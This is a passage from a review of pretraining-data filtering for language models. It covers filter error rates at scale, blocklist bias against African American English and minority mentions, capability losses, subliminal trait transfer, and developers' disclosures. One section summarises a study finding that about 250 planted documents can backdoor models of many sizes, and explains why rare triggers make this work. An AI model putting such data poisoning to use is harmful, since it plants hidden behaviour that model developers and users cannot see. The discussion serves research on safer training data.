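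Several remedies in earlier sections also rely on model-written text, including the rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining* and Geodesic's stories about well-behaved AIs. The models that wrote this text were different from the ones trained on it, so transfer was probably weak, though it may not have been zero. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring favorable views of Stalin, Catholicism and New York City from one model family to another through normal-looking text. However, Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with these subjects had survived the filters, so a better content filter might have caught them.

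For text written by people, the risk is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested. The steering account gives no reason to expect it, because a human author has no activations for a model to copy. The coding experiment is more relevant, since the suspicious reasoning was in plain English and affected other models too. If a filter removes only the open insults from a hostile forum, the remaining posts still come from hostile people, and their way of arguing might teach a model similar hostility.

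Selection itself could also introduce a trait. Blank and colleagues mention a method that selects part of a dataset so that training on it gives a model a bias that was not originally in the data. Developers often use a language model to filter data, and that model might pass on its own biases through the human text it keeps. However, the published method selects examples in order to introduce a bias, while ordinary filters do not.

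## What filtering does to a corpus of trillions of words

The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than people could check by hand. Developers of such models have to rely on automated filters, and at this scale even a very accurate filter makes a huge number of mistakes.

### A filter that is right 99% of the time

Suppose 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is harmful, or 15 billion tokens. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful text misses 150 million tokens. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text, it discards about 150 billion harmless tokens, which is nearly as many as the C4 corpus contains and about ten of every eleven tokens the filter removes.

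A second filter can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The table is based on the assumption that both filters have these error rates and make their mistakes independently.

| What the developer removes | Harmful tokens left | Harmless tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Text flagged by one filter | 150 million | 150 billion |
| Text flagged by both filters | 299 million | 1.5 billion |
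| Text flagged by either filter | 1.5 million | 298 billion |

Real filters probably make mistakes on much of the same text, so a second one would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Computing power is not the main obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed 0.1%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) classified 4.1% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as toxic. At that rate, the same filter would leave about 6 billion harmful tokens, but four-fifths of what it removed would be harmful. The assumed 0.1% better suits narrower categories such as ideological harm, which accounted for 0.24% of the sampled pages.

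Estimates also vary with the method used to judge toxicity. *Towards Safer Pretraining* put the toxic share of C4 at 2.1%, while *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using Perspective API, put it at 0.6%.

### Share or number

The 150 million leftover tokens make up about one in 100,000 tokens of the filtered corpus, but they amount to about 350,000 documents of average C4 length. Which figure matters depends on whether the share or the amount of bad text affects a model's behavior.

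*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data. By contrast, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number in Friedrich and colleagues' image generators.

These results may be compatible. Planted documents can teach a model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to an unusual trigger. If the trigger appears almost nowhere else, nearly all the text containing it is bad, however large the rest of the corpus is. An ordinary insult, by contrast, is offset by all the polite text that people have written in similar situations. On this reasoning, the number of bad documents matters when no other text covers the same subject or situation, as with the recipe for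 an obscure toxin, while their share of the corpus matters when plenty of harmless text does.

When the number of harmful documents matters, filtering gets harder as corpora grow, because a filter with a fixed error rate leaves ten times as much harmful text in a corpus ten times as large. To cut 15 billion harmful tokens to the equivalent of 250 average C4 documents, a filter could miss only about one token in 140,000. The pair of classifiers in *Safety Pretraining* missed one harmful page in 20. However, the figure of 250 refers to planted documents that an attacker designs to reinforce one another, so it isn't a danger threshold for leftover web pages, which have no common purpose.

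### Whose text the filters discard

The 150 billion harmless tokens lost to filtering are only 1% of the corpus, and developers discard far more than that for other reasons. The kind of text lost is therefore a bigger concern than the amount.

C4 is the best-documented case. Its creators removed every page containing any word on a list originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, law or politics.

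The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so they are rough. These dialects were scarce mainly for other reasons. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist.

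*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* measured the effect of stricter filters on models with 1.4 billion parameters. With the strictest filter, the chance that a model would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries after a toxic prompt fell from 87% to 41%. The filter also made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Predictions got worse for every group tested, but more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

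Even the mildest of these filters removed 15% of the documents in a corpus where 0.6% were toxic, or about 25 documents for every toxic one. It removed documents that the classifier gave more than a 20% chance of being toxic, so many of them were probably harmless by the classifier's own estimate.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar bias in methods applied after pretraining. Using a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 raised the model's perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers attribute the disparity to the classifier's training data. Annotators often mistake African American English for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities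 with toxicity.

Later audits suggest that the bias depends a lot on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports tests of seven filters on text that mentions named people. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while Perspective API removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. Two filters that select for quality rather than harmlessness removed far more, including a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. The stricter one removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men.

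*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The blocklist again stood out, having flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people.

Two student annotators, judging 500 sentences, would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure can't be applied to everything filters remove. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classified as toxic or demeaning.

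*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that removing toxic text can also reduce bias. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can express fewer prejudices about a group and still be worse at predicting what people in that group write.

### What happens to ability

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) compared toxicity filters with quality filters, which keep text that resembles sources such as books and Wikipedia. The researchers pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, then fine-tuned and tested them on a range of question-answering tasks.

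| Text removed | Data remaining | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest-quality text | 91% | +2.5% |
| The lowest-quality text, stricter filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| The highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

The toxicity filters reduced toxic output, but they also made the models worse at answering questions and at recognizing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss of training data may explain the lower scores. Data loss can't fully explain them, because the stricter quality filter removed more than half the data and the score still rose slightly. The quality filters also made toxic output more common, because text that scores high on quality can be toxic too. In the Pile, books had unusually high quality scores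 and the most profanity and sexual content.

These toxicity filters were broad, and the versions in the table removed up to 39% of the data. Narrower filters, such as those for biology and medicine, have since done less damage. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can work with noisy labels if the developer uses enough computing power in pretraining, so the error rates in the opening example are somewhat less worrying.

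The benefit of quality filters may disappear as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Some of these larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled into random order.

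Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with those for good text, but a small network lacks the room to do this. They estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

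The models were judged mainly by how well they predicted cleaner text, so the results don't show that models trained on unfiltered text behave well. The proposed explanation, that the network keeps good and bad text apart, gives some reason for concern if it is right, because such a network has learned both and the bad behavior may be latent.

False statements, unlike garbled ones, can't be recognized by their form, but they seem to be less of a problem on the web. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web documents against exam questions in four subjects. In each subject, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. A model that learns the most common answer should therefore usually be right, at least on textbook questions like these.

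### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly on models released up to 2024, and found that descriptions of harm filters had become vaguer over time. Reports on ten models or model families, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention such filters. Google's report on Gemma mentioned rules and classifiers for harmful text but gave little detail.

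Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, stage by stage, how the company filtered its training data for quality. Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model with publicly available weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The English web text, excluding technical pages, started at 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, filtering by rules of thumb about the text left 15 trillion, and filtering with a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion.

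Reflection treated mathematics, code and science pages separately because the usual rules would have discarded 80–88% of the technical web text it kept. This is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12 times the false alarms of the 99% filter. Reflection also tested popular quality classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The classifier behind the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so quality filters can evidently act as unintended content filters.

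Reflection describes its safety filtering much more briefly. It removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, sensitive personal information, and duplicates, the last partly so that the model would memorize less. For future models, it plans filters tailored to individual harms. It does not say how much text the safety filters removed or how often they were wrong.

Reflection describes its safety training as filtering followed by post-training, so it did not add good examples at earlier stages, as *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining* did. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised fine-tuning data for a separate safety model, whose behavior Reflection later merged into Beam. Some were conversations that already contained harmful material, and the model trained only on a final reply that refused to continue, which gave it examples of how to recover.

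Reflection released Beam's weights without a filter tailored to biological weapons, although O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter withstood retraining far better than safeguards added later. Reflection rated the risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.
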